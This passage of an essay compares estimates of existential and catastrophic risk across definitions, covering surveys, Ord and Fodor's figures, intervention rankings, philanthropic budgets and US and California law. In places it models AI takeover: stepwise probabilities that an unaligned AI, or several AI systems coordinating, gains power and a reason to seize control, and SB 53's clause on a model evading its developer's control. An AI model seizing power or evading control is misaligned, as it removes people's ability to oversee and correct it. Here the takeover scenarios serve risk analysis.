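Some estimates use this endpoint directly. In 2015 Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong estimated the chance that each of several hazards would end all human life or cause a collapse without recovery over the next century. According to Aird, they put nuclear war at 0.005%, climate change at 0.01% and AI at anywhere from 0% to 10%. Ord's figures are 20 times as high for nuclear war and ten times as high for climate change. His wider endpoint may explain some of the difference, but he also judged the same hazards separately.

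The broad definition also counts collapses from which people recover, so it needs data that Ord's table leaves out. Ord gets his 0.1% estimate for nuclear war by multiplying a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century by a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. If every full-scale war caused a global collapse, the risk on the broad definition would be 5%, fifty times his estimate and above his 3.3% for engineered pandemics. The pandemic risk would rise too, by an amount that depends on how often a severe outbreak would cause a collapse from which people recover.

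The broad total could therefore exceed one in six. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 9% chance of a global catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction. However, their estimate for catastrophes short of extinction cannot simply be added to Ord's table, because they also disagreed with him about the hazards.

### How the wording changes AI researchers' answers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has run several large surveys of AI researchers, but their best-known question can't show what share of AI risk is extinction. It asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so someone who expects everyone to die can give the same answer as someone who expects people to live on without power.

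In the 2022 survey, separate groups of researchers answered two versions of the question. The median estimate of the chance that future AI advances would cause such an outcome was 5%, from 149 answers. The median estimate of the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause it was 10%, from 162 answers.

The second question is narrower, because any catastrophe caused by uncontrollable AI is also one caused by advances in AI. The outcome it describes therefore can't be the more likely of the two. Few people answered, and each question went to different people, so chance could have produced the difference. But AI Impacts found the same medians, 5% and 10%, in its 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants, although only some of them answered each question. A likely explanation is that naming a specific cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

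A third group in the 2023 survey answered a question about the next 100 years only. Their median was 5%, the same as for the question with no time limit. Either most of these researchers expect any such catastrophe to come within a century, or they did not adjust their answers much for the shorter period. In both surveys, the change of wording moved the median by a factor of two, close to the difference between the lowest and highest extinction totals in the illustration above.

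The choice between the mean and the median can make a bigger difference. In the 2023 survey, a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities, which raised the mean answers to the three questions to about 16%, 19% and 14%. Aird records a similar gap among Metaculus users in July 2019. Their median estimate of the chance that no humans would be alive on 1 January 2100 was 1%, and their mean was 8%.

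### Period, effort and who was asked

Aird's database also includes older estimates by the philosopher John Leslie and the astronomer Martin Rees. The table compares some of the totals.

| Source | Endpoint | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | Extinction | Five centuries | At least 30% |
| Rees, 2003 | End of our present civilisation | To the end of the century | At least 50% |
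| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction | Before 2100 | 19% (median) |
| Metaculus, 2019 | No living humans | On 1 January 2100 | 1% (median) |
| MacAskill, 2019–20 | Existential catastrophe | 21st century | 1% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2020–2120 | 17% |

Some of the differences between the estimates come from the periods they cover. At a constant rate, Leslie's 30% over five centuries is about 7% per century, and Ord's one in six over 100 years is 13.6% over the 80 years to 2100. Ending the forecast in 2100 would therefore lower Ord's estimate by about a fifth.

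Ord and MacAskill use nearly the same endpoint, and both helped to found the effective altruism movement, yet their estimates differ by a factor of 17. The difference in period explains very little of the gap. The estimates also don't vary in a simple way with who made them, since the people at the 2008 conference gave extinction a higher probability than Ord gave the wider endpoint. Aird warns that many of the people in the database had seen one another's estimates, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

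Forecasts also depend on what the forecaster expects people to do about the risk. Ord's one in six allows for the efforts he expects humanity to make. If the world carried on mostly ignoring these dangers, his estimate would be about one in three. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah similarly put the chance of one kind of AI catastrophe at about 5% overall and about 10% without extra work by people concerned about the long-term future.

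The assumption about future effort and the definition of catastrophe can offset each other. Suppose extinction accounts for 20% of AI risk and every row doubles if people make no further effort. Without that effort, the extinction total is 12.7%. This is close to the 13.3% in the illustration where people do make the effort and extinction accounts for 90% of AI risk. Two forecasters could both say "about 13%" and disagree about how deadly AI is, how much safety work will achieve, or both.

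### What had changed by 2024

In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that existential risk from climate change had fallen and risk from nuclear war had risen. Emissions were heading for the lower part of the range that climate scientists had modelled. The IPCC had also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made the most extreme outcomes less likely. Ord noted that cutting emissions reduced the danger itself, while better knowledge of the climate showed that the danger had always been smaller than previously thought.

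On nuclear war, he cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the approaching expiry in 2026 of New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also left the field. He had not rated nuclear war higher in the book partly because he knew of no scientifically established way for a war with present arsenals to cause extinction, and no solid account of how one could permanently end civilisation. This reason would be weaker if arsenals grew.

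Ord found the changes in pandemics and AI too mixed to say whether the overall risk had risen or fallen. He gave no new numbers, explaining that he had rounded the old ones and none had changed much. Even if the risk from nuclear war had doubled and the risk from climate change had halved, his total would have risen by only 0.05 percentage points. Under the broad collapse-based definition, doubling the 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war could have added several points.

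### Fodor's estimates

The estimates of James Fodor, a critic of *The Precipice*, are much further below Ord's than a change of endpoint could explain. Fodor puts the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics over 100 years at 0.0002%, and the risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 0.05%. Ord's estimate is about 17,000 times higher for pandemics and 200 times higher for AI.

Fodor multiplies the probabilities of several steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened.

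| Engineered pandemic | Probability | Unaligned AI | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pathogen that could cause extinction is biologically possible | 1% | AI that outperforms people at nearly everything arrives this century | 50% |
| Technology can produce it this century | 10% | It gains the power to take over | 10% |
| Someone makes and releases it | 20% | It has a reason to take over | 10% |
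| Public health measures fail in all major countries | 10% | It causes extinction or keeps permanent control | 10% |
| Medicine fails to respond in time | 10% | | |

Only the pandemic estimate is limited to extinction, so part of the gap with Ord's estimate comes from the definition, though probably a small part. Even if just 1% of Ord's pandemic risk were extinction risk, his extinction figure would still be over 160 times Fodor's. They mainly disagree about whether a sufficiently deadly pathogen is possible and whether anyone would build it.

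Fodor's method lets readers see which step they dispute. Its weakness is that it multiplies several small guesses into a tiny number, and the guesses for later steps may be too low if the earlier steps have already happened. For example, a group able to build such a pathogen might also know how to defeat vaccines and quarantines. Raising each of the last two pandemic steps from 10% to 50% would make the result 25 times higher, though still far below Ord's estimate. Fodor says that nobody should take his estimates very seriously.

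Shah put his own numbers into the AI calculation. He gave 80% to the arrival of such AI, 5% to one system gaining enough power to take over, 30% to that system having a reason to do it and 99% to the result being permanent, which comes to about 1.2%. He then replaced the single system with many AI systems coordinating to take power, and gave that a 10% chance. The result was about 8%, close to Ord's 10%.

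Fodor and Shah disagree most about permanence. Fodor thinks the goals of an AI in control could change over time, as people's goals do, so a bad start might not be permanent. Shah thinks a system misaligned enough to subjugate humanity is very unlikely to stop later. Under an extinction-only definition, this dispute would no longer matter for outcomes in which people survive, and the last step would become the chance that AI kills everyone. With Greenblatt's 25% for that step, Shah's second model gives an extinction risk of 2%.

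### The optimiser's curse

When someone ranks many uncertain estimates, the item at the top is often there partly because its estimate is too high. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. The blogger titotal (2026) applies it to rankings of existential risk in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high*.

In titotal's simulation, an evaluator considers 100 threats. Most have a tiny true probability of causing extinction, and larger probabilities are progressively rarer. Each estimate contains a random error, usually within a factor of 100 in either direction. Across thousands of runs, the median overestimate of the top-ranked threat was about 60,000-fold. With ten threats, it was about 1,000-fold. If errors were usually within a factor of ten instead of 100, the overestimate would be roughly a hundredth as large.

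The curse can also change the ranking. In another version, half the threats were well understood and half were speculative, with much larger errors in their estimates. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one, but the well-understood one was actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one. Ord rates AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war. titotal suggests that if he thought the AI estimate was much more uncertain, he could accept Ord's estimates and still conclude, after correcting for the curse, that nuclear war was the greater risk.

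titotal regards the assumed distribution of true probabilities as the weakest part of the model, and there is no record of past extinctions to check it against. The model also assumes that errors in the estimates are independent, and shared errors would probably reduce the curse. Critics might add that different groups keep putting AI near the top, whereas independent random errors would usually produce a different winner each time. titotal answers that these groups influenced one another and may have inherited the same early mistake.

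Dividing Ord's 10% estimate for AI by the headline result's factor of 60,000 gives about 1 in 600,000. If his 50% chance of AI more intelligent than humanity is roughly right, the chance that people then lose control of their future would have to be about 1 in 300,000, instead of his 20%. Very few people who have studied the question claim to be that confident that people would keep control. A smaller correction is much easier to accept, and even a factor of ten would put AI at 1%, below Ord's uncorrected figure for engineered pandemics.

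The curse applies whichever endpoint a forecaster counts, but wider definitions probably make it worse. Estimates of asteroid deaths start from a count of asteroids, but a potential-based ranking adds permanent dictatorship, value erosion and other outcomes that nobody has observed, along with judgements about how much value each would destroy. Each addition is another estimate that could top the list because of a large error.

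## Which interventions keep their priority when the definition changes

A hazard can rank first even if nobody knows how to reduce it, so people deciding what to do need a ranking of interventions as well as hazards. Under any definition, the value of an intervention is

value = Σ (wᵢ × Δpᵢ)

where Δpᵢ is the amount by which the intervention lowers the probability of endpoint i, wᵢ is the weight the definition gives that endpoint, and Σ means adding up over all the endpoints. If the intervention makes an endpoint more likely, Δpᵢ is negative. In the simplest case, an endpoint that counts has a weight of 1 and any other has a weight of 0. Preventing a permanent dictatorship then has no value on an extinction-only definition, but as much value as preventing extinction on a potential-based one.

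Cost-effectiveness is value divided by cost, but funders often start with a rougher test of importance (how much harm a problem could do), tractability (how much of it extra effort would remove) and neglectedness (how little others are doing about it). Changing the definition mainly affects importance. Neglectedness can still decide which interventions rank highest, because the first money spent on a problem usually achieves the most. If each doubling of total spending brings the same benefit, the next dollar does 1,000 times as much good in a field that has received $1 million as in an equally important and tractable one that has received $1 billion. If the smaller field were one-hundredth as important, the next dollar would still do ten times as much good there.

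### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of protection. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. To kill everyone, a hazard has to get through all three:

p = c × g × e

The probability of extinction from a hazard (p) is the product of the probability that it causes a catastrophe (c), the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global (g), and the probability that the global catastrophe then causes extinction (e). If c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, p is 0.1%. Halving c, g or e halves p, so the paper advises funders to ask which of the three they can halve the most times for the same money.

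The best layer to fund depends on the hazard. A large asteroid that hits the Earth will almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so g is close to 100% and hard to reduce. Deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies makes more sense. For most hazards, the cheapest improvements in each layer run out as spending grows, so a large budget should go to all three layers, though a small one may do more in a single layer.

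Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider only extinction, but their formula can also be applied to a wider definition. If a global catastrophe is a fair substitute for collapse, the risk on the broad collapse-based definition is c × g, the chance that a catastrophe starts and becomes global, or 2% in the example. Halving e, the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction, would halve the extinction risk but leave this 2% unchanged. Halving c or g would halve both risks. Prevention and response therefore keep more of their value under the wider definition than measures that only help the last survivors. A bloodless AI takeover doesn't fit the formula, because it could ruin the future without a global catastrophe in the usual sense.

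The best kind of resilience depends on how a hazard would lead to extinction, and even one hazard can require different measures. After a nuclear war, survivors might need food to avoid starving in a nuclear winter. They might also survive the winter but never rebuild, then die in a later disaster that an advanced society could have avoided. Preventing that would require giving them the means to recover.

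The formula leaves out interactions between layers. In one of the paper's examples, travel restrictions during a pandemic slow the disease but also delay research on a treatment. The paper also doesn't work out how to divide money between hazards.

### Eight interventions compared

The ratings below are judgements about how much each intervention could reduce the risk under each definition, before considering cost. The extinction-only column uses the species version.

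| Intervention | Extinction-only | Collapse (broad) | Collapse (narrow) | Potential-based | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen detection and protective equipment | High | High | High | Medium | Mostly keeps its place |
| AI alignment research | High | Medium | High | High | Mostly keeps its place, but could help a dictator |
| Refuges | Medium | None | Low | Low | Falls |
| Resilient food | Low | High | Medium | Medium | Rises |
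| Nuclear arms control | Low | High | Medium | Medium | Rises |
| Emissions cuts | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Rises on the broad definition |
| Safeguards against AI-assisted coups | None | None | None | High | Rises, but could raise extinction risk |
| Preservation of knowledge for rebuilding | None | None | Medium | Low | Rises on the narrow definition, but could bring back dangerous weapons |

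Early detection and good masks help before anyone knows whether an outbreak will kill thousands of people or billions. They also work against pathogens nobody has seen before. They rank somewhat lower under a potential-based definition because they do little about AI takeover or dictatorship.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It ranks high on most definitions because an uncontrolled AI could kill everyone or permanently take away people's control of the future. The exception is the version of extinction that counts successors as survival. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi point out that a rule of preserving only "human-originating civilization" would not favour alignment work, because AI systems that replaced us would carry that civilisation on. Alignment could also do harm on a potential-based definition, because a ruler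 who wants to stay in power forever needs AI systems that reliably follow orders.

Refuges help most on an extinction-only definition, but researchers disagree about how much difference new ones would make. According to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, Karim Jebari proposes self-sufficient underground refuges that are always occupied. Nick Beckstead doubts that extra refuges would add much, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide similar protection. On the broad collapse-based definition, refuges have no value unless they help keep civilisation going outside.

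Resilient food and nuclear arms control gain priority when the definition includes collapse, because nuclear winter is much more likely to cause collapse than extinction. Arms control reduces the chance or size of a nuclear war, and resilient food reduces the famine afterwards. Emissions cuts also gain priority, mainly because severe warming could make wars and food crises more likely. The effect of emissions cuts on permanent losses is much less certain.

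Safeguards against AI-assisted coups might include rules that stop one official from controlling a country's military AI. They matter directly only under a potential-based definition. If the safeguards also spread powerful AI among many more groups, they would increase the risk of extinction, because one of those groups might use it to build a pathogen. Shared control over a few well-guarded systems would avoid some of this danger.

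Technical manuals and seed banks do nothing until civilisation collapses. They could then make recovery more likely, but a recovered society might regain nuclear or biological weapons before it had institutions able to control them. Records of farming, medicine and government would be safer to preserve than instructions for every technology.

### When resilient food overtakes refuges

Suppose a refuge programme and a food programme cost $100 million each and have the following invented effects. The refuges lower the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. The people they save live in a collapsed world, so the refuges raise the probability of collapse with survivors by the same amount. The food programme lowers the probability of collapse with survivors by 0.2 percentage points and the probability of extinction by 0.002 points.

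Let w be the weight of a collapse with survivors when extinction has a weight of 1. In percentage points of weighted risk removed, the two programmes achieve

refuges = 0.01 × (1 − w)

food = 0.002 + 0.2w

| Weight of collapse (w) | Refuges | Resilient food |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0100 | 0.0020 |
| 3.8% | 0.0096 | 0.0096 |
| 10% | 0.0090 | 0.0220 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.2020 |

Refuges are five times as valuable as the alternative on an extinction-only definition, where w is 0, but achieve nothing on the broad collapse-based definition, where w is 1. On the narrow collapse-based definition, w is the chance that the survivors never rebuild. A potential-based definition adds the chance that they rebuild a civilisation that the collapse has permanently damaged. Refuges rank below the alternative once w exceeds about 3.8%.

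The value of w at which resilient food overtakes refuges depends on their cost. If refuges cost only a third as much, the same money buys three times the effect, and food overtakes them when w is about 12%. In the earlier recovery example, the chance of permanent collapse is 5% and the overall chance of permanent loss is 14.5%, so refuges rank first on the narrow collapse-based definition and food ranks first on the potential-based one.

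### A published comparison of food and AI safety

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares resilient foods with AI safety research. These foods, which depend less on sunlight than ordinary crops, include mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Preparation would consist of research, pilot plants and plans for expanding production after a disaster.

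The team ran thousands of simulations with two sets of assumptions. David Denkenberger chose most of the inputs for one model and took others from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes. Anders Sandberg chose the inputs for the second. The main average assumptions about nuclear war were:

| Assumption | Survey-based model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia | 0.6% | 0.5% |
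| Share of humanity's future potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the food programme would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Programme cost | $80 million | $40 million |

Both models assume that doubling the AI safety work that would otherwise take place would prevent about 3% of the bad outcomes from AI, and that AI safety eventually receives about $3 billion. The next table shows how many times more cost-effective resilient foods are than AI safety on average. The figures in brackets are the share of simulations in which resilient foods are more cost-effective.

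| Spending on resilient foods | Survey-based model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| Next dollar now | 400 (98%) | 100 (99%) |
| Average over $100 million | 20 (92%) | 10 (97%) |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 (84%) | 4 (93%) |

Neglectedness explains much of the lead, which shrinks as the budget grows. Less than $1 million had gone directly to this use of resilient foods, so the first dollars could pay for cheap and useful steps, such as making sure political leaders know the foods exist.

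The percentages reflect uncertainty within the models, but not the chance that the models themselves are wrong. Only eight of the 32 researchers answered the survey, including some of the paper's own authors and affiliates of ALLFED, the resilient-food organisation that ran it. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that this could exaggerate both the damage from nuclear war and the benefits of food research. The average existential risk from AI in their models is also only about 5%. Using Ord's estimate of 10% would halve the ratios in the table.

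Both models measure the loss of future potential, and a different definition could reverse the result. Sandberg's model is easier to adjust because nearly all the benefit it estimates comes from nuclear war scenarios. Replacing the model's 7% loss with Ord's 2% for a full-scale nuclear war would reduce food's advantage from 100 times to about 29 times for the next dollar, and from 4 times to about 1.1 times for the 100 millionth dollar.

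The change is much larger on an extinction-only definition. If the 7% is replaced with Oman's upper estimate for extinction from nuclear winter, 1 in 10,000, the next dollar spent on food would do only about 0.14 times as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety. If only a quarter of AI catastrophes caused extinction, the ratio would rise to about 0.57, and AI safety would still rank higher. The calculation assumes that food would prevent the same share of extinctions as of other losses.

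Preparing for famine could also make leaders less afraid of nuclear war. Mikhail Gorbachev cited research on nuclear winter as a reason for cutting the Soviet arsenal, so a plan to feed survivors might weaken the case for cuts. To allow for this, the survey-based model reduces the programme's benefit by 4%, and Sandberg's model reduces it by 0.4%. These are rough guesses, but the effect would have to be many times larger to cancel the benefit.

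In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues found a 50–88% chance that spending the next $40 million or so on preparing for the loss of industry would do more good than spending it on AI safety. They still thought AI safety was more important overall and wanted it to receive more money in total.

Preparing for food shortages and working on AI safety may both be good investments even for someone who ignores future generations. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that preparing for disasters that cut world food production by about 10% would cost $0.20–$400 per expected life saved. Using their own model, they estimate $16–$12,000 for AI safety. For comparison, they give $900–$7,000 for global health programmes.

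### Why use a threshold at all?

The resilient-food models have no loss threshold. A nuclear war that destroyed 42% of the future's expected value would not count as an existential catastrophe at either of Greaves's suggested thresholds, 50% and 90%. But in the survey-based model, reducing that 42% loss still counts as a benefit of the resilient-food programme.

One possible objection to comparing definitions at all is that a careful planner could choose interventions without deciding which outcomes count as catastrophes. The planner could weight each outcome by the share of value it destroys, multiply by its probability, and choose the interventions that lead to the highest expected value.

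The objection is sound if the planner has reliable probabilities and knows how much each outcome matters. But the two food models' estimates of the loss from the same war differ by a factor of six. People also disagree about whether extinction is bad. As Greaves explains, early extinction may not be bad under theories that strongly prioritise preventing suffering over creating happiness. Two planners who dropped every definition could still choose different interventions because they weighted the outcomes differently.

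### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom proposed that people trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule of thumb "Maxipok". Under this rule, an intervention that makes the future 5% better without changing existential risk has no value.

MacAskill and Assadi object that such improvements can matter more than reducing existential risk. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, they divide an action's total effect into two parts:

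change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript x refers to the action, and b to doing nothing useful with the same time or money. Value is measured relative to existential catastrophe, which is set at 0. The first part of the formula is the gain from reducing existential risk, and the second is the gain from improving futures without such a catastrophe.

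In one thought experiment, terrorists may soon have biological weapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but its authoritarian controls would permanently make the future 5% less valuable. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, removing the extinction risk adds 1 and the controls subtract 5. The government therefore lowers expected value by 4, yet Bostrom's rule recommends it.

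The rule would work better if nearly every possible future were either very good or almost worthless. MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for this:

- Any reasonably good civilisation might gradually become close to the best possible one. They reply that a dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing arguments that might change his mind.
- There might be a limit to how good a future can be, so that many happy futures come close to it. But there may be no matching limit to how bad things can get. A small chance of an enormous amount of suffering could then outweigh all the possible good, and ensuring humanity's survival might be the wrong aim.
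- The best uses of resources might be more than 1,000 times as valuable as most others. MacAskill and Assadi are unsure about this, but point out that different groups may control different parts of space. If 30% of all resources went to the best uses, the future would have roughly 30% of the best possible value.

They also think laws, values or the division of power are at least as likely to become locked in this century as humanity is to go extinct. They suggest postponing irreversible decisions, adding clauses that require countries to renew major treaties, and spreading control over advanced AI. They would give priority to any "grand challenge" in which present decisions could change the future's expected value by at least 0.1%, which is still a threshold but far lower than 50% or 90%.

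Defenders of Bostrom's rule can reply that a rule of thumb only has to lead to better choices than the other rules people might realistically follow. Many forms of lock-in may also destroy over 90% of the future's value, in which case the rule already counts them. Governments with very different values might agree to prevent extinction or a permanent world dictatorship, but they are much less likely to agree on which future is 5% better.

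Poor estimates strengthen this reply. In the world government example, the right choice depends on whether the loss from authoritarian rule is above or below 1%. Nobody could estimate the value of humanity's entire future that precisely. A planner who tried might choose the number that supported the policy they already preferred.

A threshold can leave out permanent damage that an intervention might do to the long-term future, which amounts to estimating that damage as zero. For early detection of pathogens, the long-term side effects are probably small enough that leaving them out does little harm. Using a threshold is much riskier for interventions that reduce extinction risk by concentrating power, because these might do permanent damage.

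## How definitions steer funding, law and research

Participants in the 2022 tournament answered questions about spending as well as probability, once when they joined and again after it ended. Hadshar describes three of these questions. One asked how people would divide an extra $10,000 for "X-risk avoidance" among the hazards, and another asked how they would divide the time of 100 new researchers. The third asked them to imagine that nobody was spending anything to avoid catastrophic risks and to divide $50 billion.

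Experts gave AI the largest share on every question, and superforecasters did so on all but one. In the later survey, superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share of the $50 billion and AI the second largest.

### The next dollar and the whole budget

The $10,000 and the 100 researchers would add to existing work, so their best use depends on what other people already fund, whereas the $50 billion would be the entire budget. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters saw AI as underfunded given existing spending but still thought nuclear risk should receive more in total.

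An invented example shows that these views are consistent. Suppose each doubling of spending on a hazard brings a fixed benefit, and that benefit is twice as large for nuclear risk as for AI risk. If neither had any funding yet, nuclear risk should get about $33 billion of the $50 billion and AI risk about $17 billion. But if nuclear risk already receives $10 billion and AI risk only $1 billion, the next dollar does five times as much good if spent on AI risk. AI risk should then get all the new money until its budget reaches $5 billion.

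The change of endpoint may also have affected the answers. The $10,000 question was about existential risk, while the $50 billion question was about catastrophic risk. The superforecasters thought AI was the more likely cause of extinction but nuclear weapons the more likely cause of a catastrophe. However, they had put AI first on the $50 billion question when they joined, so the change of endpoint can't fully explain the answers. Separating the two effects would require asking about the same budget under both endpoints.

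Even large disagreements about probability made little difference to the top priority for additional spending. The AI experts' median probability of extinction by AI was about eight times the superforecasters', but both superforecasters and experts ranked AI first for the next $10,000.

### Where philanthropic money goes

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has greatly increased its spending on AI and biosecurity. The figures come from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The AI row covers technical safety research, security, and efforts to bring more people into the field.

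| Field | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

AI received 5.4 times as much funding as biosecurity in 2025. Funding was more even in the past. At the end of 2021, Cremer and Kemp counted $196 million in Open Philanthropy grants to date for AI risks and $99 million for biosecurity, a ratio of about two to one.

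Coefficient Giving explains the recent growth by saying that many experts now expect AI to transform the world sooner, perhaps within a few years. It also expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to hire and plan in advance so that they can use the money well. It does not cite a new view of what counts as a catastrophe, and its reasons support spending quickly under any definition that ranks AI highly.

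Coefficient Giving's definition of a global catastrophic risk does not explain which hazards it focuses on. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes such a risk as one that could cause "severe or even irreversible harm to humans on a global scale", and gives the example of a pandemic that collapses the world economy. Nuclear war and severe climate change would easily meet this broad definition, but Coefficient Giving focuses mainly on AI and bioengineering, where it thinks new risks could emerge as technology advances.

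A funder's emphasis on new technology could matter more than its stated endpoint. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* describes a fund for guarding against catastrophic biological risks, "especially ones from advanced technology". A funder who counted only mass death would have little reason to prioritize engineered pandemics over natural ones, since the superforecasters thought the two about equally likely to cause mass death. Prioritizing engineered pandemics makes more sense for a funder who worries about extinction or expects the technology to become much more dangerous.

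Definitions of catastrophe also do not determine how much a funder spends on catastrophic risks overall. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025. The AI and biosecurity figures in the table add up to about two-fifths of that. The funder also supports global health and farm animal welfare, so it has to decide how much to spend on catastrophic risks before a ranking of those risks can guide its spending.

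### Other funders and advisers

Longview, which advises donors, directed over $50 million in 2025 to reduce "catastrophic and existential risks", according to its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* (2025). Its AI grants included work on digital sentience, the question of whether AI systems can feel. The value of this work depends directly on the definition used. It matters little to someone who counts only the survival of *Homo sapiens*, but a good deal to someone who has to judge whether AI successors would make a future worth having.

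The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it aims to reduce global catastrophic risks, build humanity's long-term resilience and promote flourishing. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), the fund recommended 89 organisations for funding that year, with about 86% of the money for AI and 7% for biosecurity. Its aims are broad enough that it could have divided the money very differently.

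EA Funds, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and opening a Transformative AI Fund, a change of name that makes its focus on one hazard more explicit. The old fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. EA Funds says it chose a new name because the team changed and the old fund's identity was closely tied to the people who ran it. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* will not support nuclear or biosecurity work unless it overlaps with AI, though it will consider projects on digital sentience and "flourishing futures".

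Budgets sorted by hazard can mislead because some grants cover many hazards. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists, among its AI grants, $2.32 million to Global Shield for advocacy on global catastrophic risks in general. Someone adding up the list would count all of it as spending on AI.

In April 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping the arrival of AGI go well. The announcement alone is weak evidence of which definition it uses, because AI was already at the top of its list of pressing problems. The list's inclusion of extreme power concentration is better evidence, because a regime that kills nobody could belong there only if permanent losses matter even when people survive.

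### Why nuclear philanthropy shrank

Nuclear philanthropy declined for reasons that had little to do with definitions. The MacArthur Foundation, which once provided almost half of the money, aimed for a major change in how countries handle nuclear weapons materials. It decided to leave after an outside evaluation found no clear path to that goal, so it doubted whether its grants could succeed rather than whether nuclear war would be a catastrophe.

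Christian Ruhl, then a researcher at the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, estimated nuclear philanthropy at roughly $30 million a year after MacArthur left the field. Coefficient Giving spent more than ten times as much on AI in 2025. Based on the superforecasters' estimates, this gap is hard to justify by the chance of mass death alone, but easier to justify by the chance of extinction. Philanthropic budgets show only part of the effort to prevent nuclear war, because governments also employ diplomats, inspectors and soldiers to prevent it.

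Founders Pledge runs a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund that covers nuclear war as well as newer hazards. Ruhl argued that nuclear donors should give particular attention to the largest wars, including ways to stop a war from escalating after the first weapon explodes. The outcome a donor wants to prevent therefore affects what they fund even within a single hazard. A donor who wants to prevent any nuclear explosion might fund security at weapons sites, while one who wants to prevent global collapse might fund emergency communication between governments already at war.

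Longview is trying to reverse the decline. It organised a summit for wealthy donors and helped launch a $10 million Nuclear Consortium, equal to about a third of Ruhl's estimate of the whole field's annual funding.

### Legal definitions

The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a defence bill. It defines an existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", which is an extinction-only definition. The Act defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". This is close to the broad collapse-based definition, but it does not require a particular death toll or a complete collapse.

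California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI signed in September 2025, uses "catastrophic risk" for something far smaller. The risk must be that an advanced AI model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
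- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft if a person had done it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The tournament's threshold, a tenth of humanity, is about 16 million times as large as 50 people. The table shows how the three legal definitions apply to several outcomes.

| Outcome | Existential risk (US Act) | Global catastrophic risk (US Act) | Catastrophic risk (SB 53) |
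|---|---|---|---|
| A pathogen designed with expert-level AI help kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A nuclear war without AI kills half of humanity | No | Yes | No |
| A chemical attack with expert-level AI help kills 60 people | No | No | Yes |
| AI helps a dictator rule the world forever | No | Arguably | Only if a listed kind of incident causes enough harm |
| People gradually lose all influence to AI | No | Arguably | No |
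| Technology stops advancing, but people live well | No | Probably not | No |

SB 53's low threshold makes the law practical to apply. A developer can prepare for an incident that kills 60 people, and a court can recognise one, but neither can wait for proof that humanity's potential is gone. However, because the law requires a single incident, it excludes the slow loss of human influence, even if the eventual harm is far greater. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it offers little protection against a ruler who gains power over AI by legal means.

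The US Act required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), which Henry Willis and colleagues prepared in response, covers six hazards: asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, rapid and severe climate change, nuclear war, and AI. It does not cover permanent dictatorship or stagnation. The legal definitions do not fully explain this omission, since a global dictatorship could well "set back human civilization". The Act also lists hazards to assess, and these are physical disasters and emerging technologies rather than political outcomes, so an official who follows the list may never have to decide whether a dictatorship counts.

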